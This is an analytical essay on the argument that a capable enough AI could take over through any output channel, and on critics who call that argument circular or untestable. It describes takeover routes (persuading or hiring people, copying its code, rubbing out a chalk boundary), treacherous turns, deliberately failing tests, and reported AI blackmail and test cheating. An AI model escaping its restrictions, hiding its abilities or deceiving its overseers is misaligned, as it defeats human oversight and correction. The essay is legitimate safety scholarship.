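# The any-channel argument about AI takeover and the objection that it presumes near-omnipotent intelligence

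## The claim that any output channel is enough, and the objection to it

Proponents of the any-channel argument hold that a sufficiently capable artificial intelligence could acquire overwhelming power through any output channel of moderate bandwidth, including text that people read. A channel is any route by which a system's outputs affect the world, such as an internet connection, a robot arm, a chat window, or a printed report that somebody acts on. If they are right, developers cannot make such a system safe by keeping it away from machinery and networks while they still read its answers. The claim concerns only what an AI could do, and whether it would want power is a separate dispute about the goals that training produces.

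Critics have objected for about a decade that the claim depends entirely on the word "sufficiently". They say that proponents assume, without saying so, a mind with almost no limits, and that a statement about such a mind is either empty or irrelevant to any machine people will build.

### The wording of the claim

The best-known statement of the claim is in *AGI Ruin* (2022) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. *AGI Ruin* lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, an AI with a wide range of human-level abilities), will kill everyone. In point 2, Yudkowsky claims that an AI whose cognitive powers are "sufficiently high" could start from "any medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence" and work its way up, without much trouble, to overwhelming power that no longer relies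 on human infrastructure.

Yudkowsky makes a stronger companion claim in passing at point 10, which is mainly about training. He argues there that developers cannot teach a lethally dangerous system to be safe by running it, seeing whether its outputs kill or deceive the operators, and correcting it afterwards. He adds in parentheses that even looking at the outputs is risky, because "being able to produce outputs that humans look at" would probably be enough for an AGI generally much smarter than humans to find its way past them. He thinks this especially likely in the real world, where developers train systems on terabytes of internet text and so do not keep them ignorant of their own origins.

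Point 2 defines the required ability only as whatever is sufficient. In point 10, Yudkowsky sets it at "much smarter than human" and reduces the required channel to anything a person looks at. This is a stronger claim, though his "probably" weakens it slightly, and someone could disagree with it without disputing the meaning of a word.

### Capability, channel and power

Both statements relate a system's capability, the channel it has, and the power it gains. Write P(c, k) for the power that a system of capability c can gain through channel k, and W for the amount that counts as overwhelming. According to the any-channel argument, every channel k of at least medium bandwidth has a capability threshold c* such that P(c, k) ≥ W whenever c ≥ c*. The formula doesn't fix the value of c*, which could be just above the level of the best human experts or far beyond anything that engineers will ever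 build. If P(c, k) stays below W for some channel however large c becomes, that channel has no threshold and the claim is false for it.

Shortly after the essay appeared, eight members of the alignment team at the AI company DeepMind published anonymous reactions to its list of arguments in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022). Point 2 was among the arguments they agreed with most. Their three comments on it each concern a different one of the three variables. One researcher agreed but noted that "sufficiently high" is "doing a lot of the work here". Another mostly agreed, but said that a lot depends on what "medium-bandwidth" means and on how carefully people monitor the system. This researcher thought that a text-only system advising many people who tend to defer to it would probably be enough for a takeover if its developers were not being careful, though perhaps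 not by the mechanism Yudkowsky had in mind. The remaining comment broadened the result to include the possibility that the system might use human institutions and infrastructure for its own ends. In Yudkowsky's version, the system ends up with power that needs no human infrastructure, which presumably takes more ability to achieve than seizing existing companies and governments.

The team also reported that the exercise was difficult in general because people often agreed with an argument as stated but disagreed about how much it mattered for the actual risk. Point 2 is open to this reaction, because a reader can accept that some threshold exists and still think it very remote.

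### What the nanotechnology example was for

Yudkowsky illustrates point 2 with a sketch of a route through nanotechnology. The system uses internet access and an unwitting human helper to get a small amount of physical work done, and that work leads to self-replicating machines that no longer depend on people. Yudkowsky calls this a "lower-bound model", since if a human can think of one route that physics allows, a far more capable system could find that route or a better one. Proving that the nanotechnology would not work would therefore not refute point 2, though it would remove Yudkowsky's worked example.

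Yudkowsky recalls that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold without planet-sized computers, and says this objection has become less common since AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure program. His point is a fair reply to that objection, but it doesn't support the other steps of the sketch.

*Set Sail For Fail?*, a post on the blog Nintil, excludes nanotechnology, runaway self-improvement and any persuasion beyond that of the most skilled human con artist. It still finds plausible routes to catastrophe for a system with fast reactions, perfect memory and superior planning, but these depend heavily on the system's surroundings. In a society where anonymous customers can rent computing power and people deal with each other through screens, an AI can impersonate humans and hire them. According to the post, the same AI in a small data center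 in the middle of the Amazon jungle could do nothing of interest. What an AI can do through a channel therefore depends on what the channel connects to as well as on its width.

### How capable a superintelligence is

Most versions of the argument feature a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans at almost every cognitive task. The objection is that such a system would have to be nearly omnipotent, a charge Yudkowsky had rejected some years before *AGI Ruin*. His *Superintelligent* (2016) defines a superintelligence as a system that, in every cognitive domain, is either better than all humans by a significant margin or at least optimal. "Optimal" covers tasks at which nobody can do better, such as tic-tac-toe, where a superintelligence cannot beat a competent human if both play by the rules. A superintelligence is therefore neither omnipotent nor omniscient, but Yudkowsky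 warns that "bounded" does not imply "small". His example is a supernova, which is only finitely hot but still too hot for a flame-retardant suit to offer protection.

Yudkowsky does assume that no human could think of a plan that would serve the system's goals better than the one it is following. This is a strong assumption, but it only compares the system with people. It leaves open whether the plan would succeed, since even the best possible plan for gaining power through a chat window might be a poor one.

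Other writers use different thresholds. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson define superintelligence as a system with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, constrained only by the laws of physics. They chose this extreme because any limit on such a mind also applies to every lesser one, and they observe that people often tacitly assume its power would be practically unbounded. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, write instead that strong superiority on one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage. "Sufficiently capable" can thus mean anything from a partial edge over humans to the physical limit of thought. The objection about near-omnipotence is fair when the claim uses the phrase in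 the strongest of these senses but not in the weakest.

### The objection since 2016

The objection is older than the essay it is now usually raised against. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski complained in his talk *Superintelligence* (2016) that believers had given AI all the attributes of God. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), found no evidence that intelligence can expand without limit. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) warned that claims about a technology advanced enough to look like magic cannot be falsified. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *We're told to fear robots* (2018), called it a fallacy to treat intelligence as a "miraculous elixir" that can solve any problem.

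*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* prompted more objections. Jakub Kraus argued in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025) that intelligence is not the same as power. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, wrote in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* (2026) that the book's definition of intelligence already contains its conclusion. Two more critics replied to other warnings in 2026. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, denied in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* that self-improvement can accelerate indefinitely, and the computer scientist Cal Newport dismissed superintelligence in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale* as something nobody knows how to build.

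Some of the evidence in the older pieces is out of date. Pinker knew of no project to build an AGI, but seven years later Kraus reported that some AI executives were explicitly planning to build superintelligence. Brooks noted that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming class, which today's models do easily. The points about limits and falsifiability did not depend on those facts, so they still need to be answered.

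### Three complaints that critics run together

One complaint is that the claim is true by definition. If "sufficiently capable" just means "capable enough to take over", point 2 is true but uninformative. Chilson makes a similar complaint about the word "intelligence". Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as the work of predicting the world and steering it. Chilson argues that if steering is part of intelligence, any sufficiently intelligent system shapes the world by definition. Yet an economist can understand markets without directing them. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they define intelligence by what it does, much as one might define an engine as anything that turns non-mechanical energy into motion. That seems reasonable, but the definition doesn't settle how well any given system can predict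 or steer.

Another complaint is that nothing could refute the claim. If a critic shows that one route to power is closed, a proponent can answer that a cleverer system would find a different route, one that humans cannot foresee. This answer has some merit, since a spectator can be sure that a much stronger Go program will win without being able to predict its moves. Yudkowsky calls this combination of confidence in the outcome and ignorance of the means "Vingean uncertainty". But Nintil points out that when people take this answer to its extreme and assume that an AGI "will always axiomatically find a way out", they have no reason to examine how it would win, and few people do. Being untestable is a different fault from being true by definition, because a statement about a machine that does not yet exist can have plenty of content and still be impossible to test at present.

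Another objection is that real returns to intelligence are too low for the claim to matter. These returns are how much more a system achieves in the world for each gain in cognitive ability. Kelly calls the belief that only a lack of thinking holds progress back "thinkism", and points out that experiments on living cells can't run faster than the cells do. Pinker quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam on an AI that designs a faster chip in an instant but then has to wait for a factory to make it. Kraus also counts opposition as an obstacle, since AI companies could tighten their security, cheap language models could monitor a suspect system's messages, and billions of humans and rival AI agents might resist any single AI that tried to take over. Newport goes furthest and argues that nobody can build a superintelligent machine, so there would be no returns at all.

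The first complaint is that point 2 is true by definition, and the second is that it is false, because power levels off however clever the system is. Both can be right only if they rely on different readings of "sufficiently". Chilson makes both complaints a few paragraphs apart in the same review, calling the argument a tautology and also mistaken, because markets, societies and ecosystems resist prediction and control even by a superintelligence.

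One of the DeepMind researchers imagined an adviser that communicates only by text and whose recommendations many people tend to follow. This example shows why the complaints need different answers. Someone who claims that a sufficiently capable adviser would end up in control can avoid circularity by describing its ability without mentioning control, for instance by saying that it forecasts and negotiates better than any human. Suppose developers then build that adviser, and after some years its clients are richer but it controls nothing. A proponent who responds that it was not capable enough has made the claim untestable. To keep it testable, the proponent would have to say beforehand which adviser, over what period, would count as a failed prediction. Even with both repairs, nobody would yet know whether better advice brings more control or mostly goes unused while clients wait for permits,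 laboratory results and each other. Settling that requires evidence about permits, laboratories and clients, which better wording can't supply.

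## Whether "sufficiently capable" makes the claim true by definition

Readers take at least three different claims from point 2 of *AGI Ruin*, a single sentence, and these claims differ in where they put the capability threshold. Evidence about permits, laboratories and clients matters a great deal to one of them and hardly at all to another.

### Where the threshold lies

The weakest claim takes the channels one at a time. With P(c, k) again standing for the power gained and W for overwhelming power, it is:

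∀k ∃c* ∀c ≥ c*: P(c, k) ≥ W

This is the earlier formula with its quantifiers written out: ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is some". On this channel-by-channel reading, each channel can have a different threshold. The single-threshold reading puts c* first, so that one level has to serve for every channel:

∃c* ∀k ∀c ≥ c*: P(c, k) ≥ W

The difference is like that between "every lock has a key" and "one key opens every lock". The near-term reading keeps the second formula and adds the condition c* ≤ s, where s is the capability of the best systems developers will build within the planning period.

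The channel-by-channel reading is easy to defend, since no fact about an existing machine counts against it. It still has some content, because in some contests no level of ability is enough to win. A commenter on *The Futility of Intelligence*, a 2012 post on the forum LessWrong, gave the example of checkers, which ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. A person who could look up the perfect moves would tie with even the most brilliant opponent. Anyone who accepts the channel-by-channel reading must therefore believe that gaining power through text differs from checkers in this respect, which is a modest claim about the world.

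If there are finitely many channels, the single-threshold reading follows, since the highest threshold is enough for every channel. But that threshold might be extremely high. Takeover through a chat service with thousands of trusting clients might require a system only a little better than a good human adviser, while takeover through a printed report that one suspicious engineer reads and then burns might require a system nobody will ever build.

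The claim is a reason for alarm only if "sufficiently capable" refers to AI that could arrive soon. A threshold that could be a million times beyond next year's model doesn't help a company decide whether to release that model. MIRI's *The Problem* explicitly takes the near-term position. It says that MIRI would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and that the institute's research scientists expect "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade.

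There is still reason for alarm even if only one channel that developers open has a threshold below s, as in the DeepMind researcher's example of a text-only adviser whom many people trust. The word "any" matters for the separate question of whether developers could make the same system safe by giving it a narrower channel.

### How an argument slides between readings

The wording of *AGI Ruin* shows how easily a reader can move from a claim that is true by definition to an alarming one. Point 2 requires only "sufficiently high" powers. In point 3, Yudkowsky describes examples of a dangerous level of intelligence by what the system can do. One system is smart enough to build nanotechnology and to get onto the internet without permission. Another is smart enough to treat humans as "manipulable machinery" and has some two-way contact with them. Any system that fits these descriptions is dangerous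 by definition. In point 10, he instead compares the system with people, writing that "anything substantially smarter than you poses a threat".

Getting from the deeds to the comparison requires the premise that a mind substantially smarter than a person could do at least one of the deeds. Yudkowsky's point 1 comes closest to supplying it. DeepMind's program AlphaZero surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself, and Yudkowsky infers that human ability will not be an upper limit for AGI either. This is a good reason to expect large values of c, but it gives little evidence about P(c, k), since winning at Go gives a program no power over anyone.

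In the introduction to a later edition of the essay, MIRI separates the claim that people will probably soon build AIs far smarter than themselves from the claim that this seems very dangerous, and says the essay is about the danger. That is a fair way to divide the argument, but readers have to look elsewhere for reasons to think such AIs will be built soon.

Definitions of "superhuman" can also include part of the conclusion. *The simple case for AI catastrophe in four steps* (2026) begins by claiming that the largest technology companies are building systems that will become better than humans at "almost all economically and militarily relevant tasks". Describing a system as better than its opponents at nearly everything that matters in a war already assumes much of the conclusion that they would lose one. The substantive claim is that the companies will succeed, which the essay says will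 "probably" happen unless somebody stops them. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, uses "superhuman" for systems "somewhat more capable than the most capable human". Takeover does not follow from that description, so anyone who adopts it has to argue for takeover separately.

*Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, an essay on the blog Internet of Bugs, finds two definitions in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares write of AI "smarter than humanity collectively" and of AI that "exceeds every human at almost every mental task". The essay points out that chess programs beat every living player, but working out how to build the first one took humanity's collective intelligence and a lot of trial and error. The definitions do differ, since a system could outdo each person separately and still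 fall short of what millions of people can do together. A takeover would presumably meet opposition from many of them. The essay also charges that the ambiguity is deliberate, which is much harder to support.

### Winning as part of the meaning of "intelligence"

A proponent can also make the claim true by building success into the word "intelligence". *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, a 2026 LessWrong post, does this openly. It traces the word to the Latin for "choose between" and defines intelligence as whatever quantity allows you to choose what happens, even against active opposition. Under this definition, building an AI more intelligent than all humans is the same as giving up control: "That is what the concept means, there are no extra argument steps necessary."

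The inference is valid, but the definition makes it useless as a warning. Nobody could call a machine more intelligent than humanity until they knew that it would prevail over humanity's opposition, and that is the point in dispute. The post also states that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have the explicit goal of building exactly this thing. What AI companies have announced is closer to a system that beats the best humans at most tasks. They could build that and still be able to overrule it. (The post has a separate argument, about how small advantages add up in competitive games, that does not rest on the etymology.)

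Most definitions in the field are less blunt. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* quotes the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who say intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". "The more intelligent side wins" is a tautology again if the only environment that counts is a struggle with humans for control. But if that struggle is one environment among thousands, a system could do better than humans on average and still lose it. People who use this definition seldom say which they mean.

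### Patel on Stalin and the physicists

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran into this problem when he defined intelligence, in a conversation, as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains (Patel 2026, *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*). The other person asked whether Donald Trump was then the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel grants that these leaders are competent and clever, but nobody imagines a superintelligence as a more extreme version of Trump. By Patel's definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived, because the definition in effect equates intelligence with power.

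One could instead define intelligence as skill with abstract concepts and mental rotation of shapes. But the most powerful people are not the best at this ("The physicists are not running the world"), and Patel suspects that it correlates with extreme power even more weakly than height does.

Patel thinks that games such as Go and Diplomacy have misled people, because the games' designers set out to reward strategic reasoning in isolation. Outside games, power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to work with you. Trump is powerful because he gets authority from the US government, which hundreds of millions of people regard as legitimate. Patel claims that developers are currently making AI smarter by training it on economically valuable tasks such as coding, and that ability at these tasks is not strongly correlated with power. Patel does not deny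 that an AI could seek power, or that a digital mind could have Trump's skills and drives.

Patel argues that intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. Citing the economist Garett Jones, Patel reports that IQ correlates only modestly with a person's income, while national IQ correlates strongly with national outcomes, because smarter societies cooperate and save more. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain, which had many people like him, built a global empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by ordinary capitalist means, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone.

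The Stalin example is a sound objection to the definition. The argument from physicists is weaker because it compares people with other people, whose abilities are fairly similar. One of Patel's readers asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Also, very few people can hold high office at once, so most clever people will be out of power even if cleverness greatly helps people get it. A reader of the copy on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that an AI might combine a great physicist's understanding with Trump's social intuition, and might run as thousands of cooperating copies. This is a serious reply if, as Patel says, it is groups of clever minds that become powerful.

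For the any-channel argument, the essay replaces a vague question with a better one, which is how good a system with only a text channel would have to be at getting people to trust it or hand it authority. People do both based on what they read. Nobody yet knows how good it would have to be, and scores on coding tests may reveal little about it. Patel's own forecast is not especially reassuring, since AI-run firms that outcompete everyone else would gain a great deal of power without outwitting anybody.

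### Dividing by resources

A commenter raised Patel's objection with Yudkowsky in 2008. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky had proposed to measure how strongly a mind steers events by how small a target it hits. If there are N possible outcomes, and the mind would like n of them at least as much as the one it got, the score is log₂(N/n) bits. If only one outcome in a million is at least that good, the score is about 20 bits. The commenter objected that it was unclear what distinguished this from wealth and power, which also let people reach unlikely goals.

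Yudkowsky replied that intelligence was not the same as raw bits in some arbitrary domain, and that his next post would explain the difference. *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, according to a summary of the post, divides the score by the resources the mind needed, or by the work that had already gone into making it. This lowers Stalin's rank because he had the whole Soviet state to work with, although how he gained control of it would still count in his favor.

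Defining intelligence as achievement divided by resources also keeps the claim from being true by definition. Suppose, crudely, that what a side achieves equals its efficiency times its resources. An AI that is ten times as efficient as its human opponents but has a thousandth of their resources then achieves a hundredth as much. A more intelligent system can therefore lose, so the claim that it would win needs evidence about how quickly it could gather resources through its channel.

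### Putting "magic" for "intelligence"

In *The Futility of Intelligence*, the LessWrong user XiXiDu objected to the word "intelligence" for a different reason. The post closely follows Yudkowsky's own 2007 essay, *The Futility of Emergence*, which criticized people for explaining things by calling them "emergent". XiXiDu made the same criticism of people who explain how an AI would win by saying that it is intelligent, and offered two tests. One is to delete the word and see whether the sentence still tells you as much. The other is to replace it with "magic", which turns one of the examples into "Superhuman magic is able to use the internet to gain physical manipulators".

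Point 2 does badly on the second test. "A system with sufficiently strong magic, given any medium-bandwidth channel, will not find it difficult to gain overwhelming power" explains how the system would gain power about as well as the original does.

Several commenters defended the word because it rules out other explanations. Saying that a cheetah won a race because it is fast rules out a head start, and saying that General Lee won battles because he was intelligent rules out a larger army and plain luck. Another commenter agreed only in part, because skill is hard to tell from luck at a distance. One in sixteen generals who are no better than their opponents will win four even battles in a row and look like a genius. To tell the two apart, others suggested writing down predictions beforehand or checking whether the general is also good at chess and wargames.

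Replacing "intelligence" with "magic" loses these checks. Someone who calls a general intelligent is also making predictions about chess and wargames that could turn out wrong, whereas crediting the general with magic predicts nothing else. The substitution test is therefore a fair criticism of people who use "intelligence" only to explain how an AI would take over, but not of those who have measured the ability in other ways.

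### Dropping the word

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that what matters is power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment. They divide the feared takeover into two steps, from capability to power and from power to loss of control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely. People who worry about superintelligence tend to think that nobody can block the first step, so they try to give AI safe goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would block that step with measures such as audits, monitoring and restricted access.

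Once the steps are separated, the claim that capability leads to power could be false. Proponents of the any-channel argument have to defend it, since they hold that restricting access would fail against a capable enough system.

Narayanan and Kapoor come close to a tautology themselves when they write that AI is in no useful sense more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI. A team that includes the AI can always match it by doing whatever it recommends, as long as the AI cooperates. The any-channel argument is about an AI that does not cooperate.

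The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that a vague word can still be useful at the extremes. It draws on a satirical 2017 paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses the standard objections to superintelligence to argue that no machine could be larger than a human. Size is hard to define too, since nobody can say whether a snake 40 feet long and 6 inches wide is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. Likewise, Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, even though nobody can say whether he was smarter than Einstein.

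This is a good answer to anyone who thinks "more intelligent than humans" has no meaning. It helps least with the near-term reading if the threshold is not far above the best humans. The condition c ≥ c* assumes a single scale for ranking systems, and that assumption is weakest near the human level, where, as the forecasters admit, an AI may be smarter than people in some senses and dumber in others.

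### Measuring ability on something other than power

As with the text-only adviser, a definition by performance avoids circularity if the performance is on something other than gaining power. A chess program, for example, earns its rating against other programs, and the rating then predicts how it will do against a person it has never played. *Measuring Optimization Power* similarly requires that the assumption of a mind at work improve predictions enough to justify its added complexity. Testers could likewise rate an AI on other tasks, then use the rating to predict how much control it would gain through a particular channel.

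Such predictions might not hold for other types of task. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* warns that excellent performance on one type of task, such as an IQ test, does not justify assuming broader abilities. It also warns critics that an AI's failure at an obvious task does not by itself show that it lacks outstanding general intelligence. If Patel is right about where power comes from, tests of how well a system wins trust would be more useful than tests of how well it writes code.

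A sentence that is true by definition can still matter once somebody builds the thing it describes. "A strong enough engine beats you at chess" is trivial if "strong enough" means "able to beat you", but people learned that such an engine was possible by building engines and playing against them. They could not have worked out from the definition how strong an engine had to be, or when one would arrive.

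The any-channel argument is in the same position. Once testers measure capability on tasks other than gaining power, the channel-by-channel reading becomes a conjecture that no channel is like checkers, which has no bearing on any particular machine. The near-term reading becomes two factual claims: a system that reaches some stated level on those tests could gain overwhelming power through a channel its developers have opened, and developers will soon build a system at that level. Neither claim follows from the meaning of "intelligence", so a proponent needs evidence for both.

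## Whether any observation could count against the claim

Several critics think no observation could count against the claim. They are nearly right about the channel-by-channel reading. If a system of capability c tries to gain power through some channel and fails, the failure shows only that the channel's threshold lies above c. A proponent can respond to every later failure in the same way. Only a proof that the channel is like checkers, with a ceiling that keeps every system below W, would refute the claim.

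The near-term reading is easier to refute, because it puts the threshold within reach of the best systems that developers will soon build. If they build such a system and give it a medium-bandwidth channel, and it tries in earnest to gain power but makes no progress, the near-term reading is false. As with the text-only adviser, the proponent has to name the system and the period in advance.

### Magic, religion and open-ended lists

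Brooks warns that nobody can refute claims about technology that looks like magic. He imagines handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton, who sees it play films and music, light up the dark and do arithmetic at great speed. Newton has no idea how it works, so he doesn't know what it cannot do. He might expect it to run forever, as a prism does, and he might wonder whether it could turn lead into gold. Brooks thinks people are in the same position with AI far beyond today's. When he questions whether AGI is something to fear, people tell him that he doesn't understand how powerful it will be, and he answers that this is not an argument.

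Brooks is right that ignorance of a machine's limits is no evidence that it has none. But Brooks also asks whether Newton would guess that the phone could let him talk to people anywhere in the world, and Newton presumably would not. He would underestimate the phone in some ways and overestimate it in others, so not knowing the limits of a future AI is no reason to assume they are low. Newton could also learn some of the phone's limits by keeping it for two days and watching the battery die. People can start testing claims about a machine as soon as they have it or a similar but weaker one.

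*Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the reasoning of the investor Marc Andreessen. By its account, he classes claims without testable hypotheses as religious speculation and adds that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. He also sees a contradiction in the idea of an AI that is capable enough to destroy the world but so limited that a bug or a blindly followed rule could derail it. If that were a real contradiction, it would refute the claim without any experiment. But this objection concerns an AI's goals, which the any-channel argument leaves aside.

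Other readers object that the argument offers too many routes to disaster. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes many, and a critic who rebuts one still faces the rest. This objection is weak as long as the list is finite, since critics can work through it one item at a time. Airplanes can also crash in many ways, but that doesn't make safety engineering unfalsifiable. The objection becomes a good one when the list also includes any route that nobody has thought of, because critics can't examine that item.

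### Tests that a clever system could fake

In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, Danaher raises the subtler worry that proponents may have a reason to dismiss any test result. Danaher compares this to a debate about God. Critics of religion point to suffering that seems to serve no purpose, such as a deer dying unseen in a forest fire, and infer that it probably serves none, which would be evidence against a good and all-powerful God. Skeptical theists reply that humans know too little to make this inference, because God may have reasons they cannot understand.

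Some of Bostrom's critics similarly propose testing an AI in a sealed environment and releasing it only after it has behaved well many times. Bostrom replies that a sufficiently intelligent but unfriendly AI would behave well until it was too strong for human opposition to matter, and then take what he calls a "treacherous turn". It might also fail some of the harder tests on purpose to seem less capable. In both debates, one side infers how things are from how they seem, and the other rejects the inference by appealing to a mind that understands more than humans do.

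Danaher argues that if an AI can hide its abilities this well, a dangerous one might already exist, and he offers Google's self-driving car and IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson as candidates. He describes two opposite responses. One could call this absurd and go back to cautious testing, much as people ignore David Hume's argument that past sunrises don't prove there will be another. Or one could accept it and conclude that even Bostrom is not worried enough and that people should shut down AI research now. Danaher doesn't choose between these responses, but he asks the participants in the debate to settle what standard a scenario has to meet, since at present a merely possible one can have enormous influence.

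The any-channel argument is harder to test if systems hide their abilities than if they fake good behavior. A system that fails to gain power through text in a test may have been unable to, or may have been holding back. But a system has to be fairly capable to fake failure convincingly, so poor results from weaker systems can be taken at face value. And if a model did much worse than its weaker predecessors, testers would have reason to suspect that it was holding back.

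### The Mechanize essay

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticizes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as unfalsifiable. All three work at Mechanize, an AI company. They mainly criticize the book's theory of what AIs will want. Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote the book, expect current training methods to produce AIs with strange preferences that nobody intended. Barnett and colleagues ask the theory's defenders for testable predictions about earlier systems, and call the theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if there are none. They say it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof.

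Barnett and colleagues write that millions of people use AI every day and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its motives, because its developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues object that one could say the same of anybody. In their example, a coworker who brings cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, but the poisoning theory is implausible without specific evidence. They also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to foresee today's language models and later claimed that these models had always been compatible with their theory.

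Yudkowsky and Soares do cite evidence, including AIs that resorted to blackmail, cheated on coding tasks or flattered their users. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are human failings, so they support a theory of human-like drives over one of alien drives. That may be true, but it is hard to reconcile with their main charge, that the theory of alien drives is unfalsifiable, because evidence that favors a rival theory counts against this one.

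Most of this dispute has no bearing on the any-channel argument, which is about whether a system that wanted power could get it. Nobody doubts that the coworker could poison the office, and the only question is whether the coworker wants to. Millions of friendly conversations are almost no evidence of whether an unfriendly system could gain control by persuading people.

The demand for predictions about earlier systems does apply to the any-channel argument. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap between a time before, when an AI is too weak to kill everyone, and a time after, when it would succeed if it tried. If the argument implied nothing about systems below that threshold, the first evidence for it would be the takeover itself. Barnett and colleagues instead expect a wide range of intermediate cases, and give Microsoft as an example of something powerful that cannot take over the world.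 If they are right, P(c, k) rises gradually, and researchers could observe AI systems' power growing well before it reaches W.

Some outcomes are easier to predict than the path to them. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly decay within an hour. Physicists can say this because they have measured decay many times, but nobody has a comparable theory of takeover. A better model for proponents is an astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit Earth in ten years and can also say where it will be next month. Similarly, someone who claims that an AI will soon be able to take over through a text channel should be able to say what an AI will be able to do through that channel next year.

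### Who has to prove what

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2017) argues that people often misuse falsifiability to shift the burden of proof. The philosopher Karl Popper made falsifiability a criterion for calling a theory scientific, and used swans as an example. A single black swan refutes "all swans are white", but no number of white swans can refute "at least one swan isn't white". Häggström coined "vulgopopperian" for someone who finds such an asymmetry in every dispute, always in favor of the view they already prefer.

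Häggström's example is a seminar by two colleagues, Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi. He says they assumed that superintelligence is out of reach before 2100 until somebody builds one, and dismissed evidence to the contrary as showing a "mere logical possibility". Häggström points out that an opponent could just as well assume that superintelligence is within reach until somebody identifies a definite obstacle, such as a proof that it could be found only by a blind search through an immense number of designs. He thinks both positions are arbitrary. When Dubhashi compared the risk to that of a black hole at the CERN particle collider destroying the world, Häggström replied that physicists have strong arguments that the collider is safe, and that nobody has produced anything similar for AI.

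Neither "no AI built this decade could take over through text" nor its denial is the default, though the two need not be equally probable. Someone might start with a low probability of takeover because nothing like it has ever happened, and Andreessen's demand for extraordinary proof is best read this way. People have to defend that starting probability with reasons, but it has nothing to do with whether the claim is testable.

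Rival theories can also both be untestable. If an alarming theory and a reassuring one predict the same observations until 2035, nothing seen before then can favor either, so a critic who calls the alarming theory untestable until 2035 has to say the same of the reassuring one. This symmetry breaks down without a deadline, because no number of years without a takeover can disprove "there will be a takeover someday," while a takeover tomorrow would disprove "there will never be a takeover." Setting a date removes most of this difference, because the prediction of a takeover would then be false if the date passed without one.

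Probability theory adds a constraint on anyone who claims to learn from evidence. For a hypothesis H and a possible observation E:

P(H) = P(H | E) P(E) + P(H | not E) P(not E)

Present belief in H is thus an average of what that belief would be after seeing E and what it would be after not seeing E. If seeing E would raise the belief, not seeing E must lower it. A proponent who would count a takeover as evidence for the claim must therefore count the absence of a takeover as evidence against it, even if only very slight evidence.

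### Claims that are dangerous to test

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, point out that nobody should test by experiment whether AI will cause human extinction unless they are already confident that it won't. Less direct experiments usually require powerful AI too, so they add to any risk that exists. This differs from Brooks's complaint, which is that a hypothesis about magic can't be tested at all.

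Kovarik and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that virtually any goal, if an AI pursues it to the extreme, results in human extinction, but they don't take a side on whether the danger is real. They call this the weak version because it only concerns the limit of extreme optimization, unlike a quantitative version, which would estimate how much optimization it takes to cause extinction. The channel-by-channel and near-term readings differ in much the same way.

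The paper examines an argument with a premise closely related to the any-channel argument, namely that restrictions on an AI will by default fail against a "sufficiently powerful agent". Its example is a robot whose makers have drawn a chalk circle around it and told it to stay inside. The robot could persuade a person to carry out its instructions, upload a copy of its code to a nearby computer, rub out the chalk, or do something that nobody foresaw.

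To evaluate these routes in theory, researchers would need a model world with the relevant features, such as people who respond flexibly to the robot, or physical restrictions that the robot can break. Each feature makes the model harder to analyze. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that an informative model may be too complex to prove things about. Since experiments could also be too dangerous, they suggest that extinction by AI might be "invisible to existing scientific methods".

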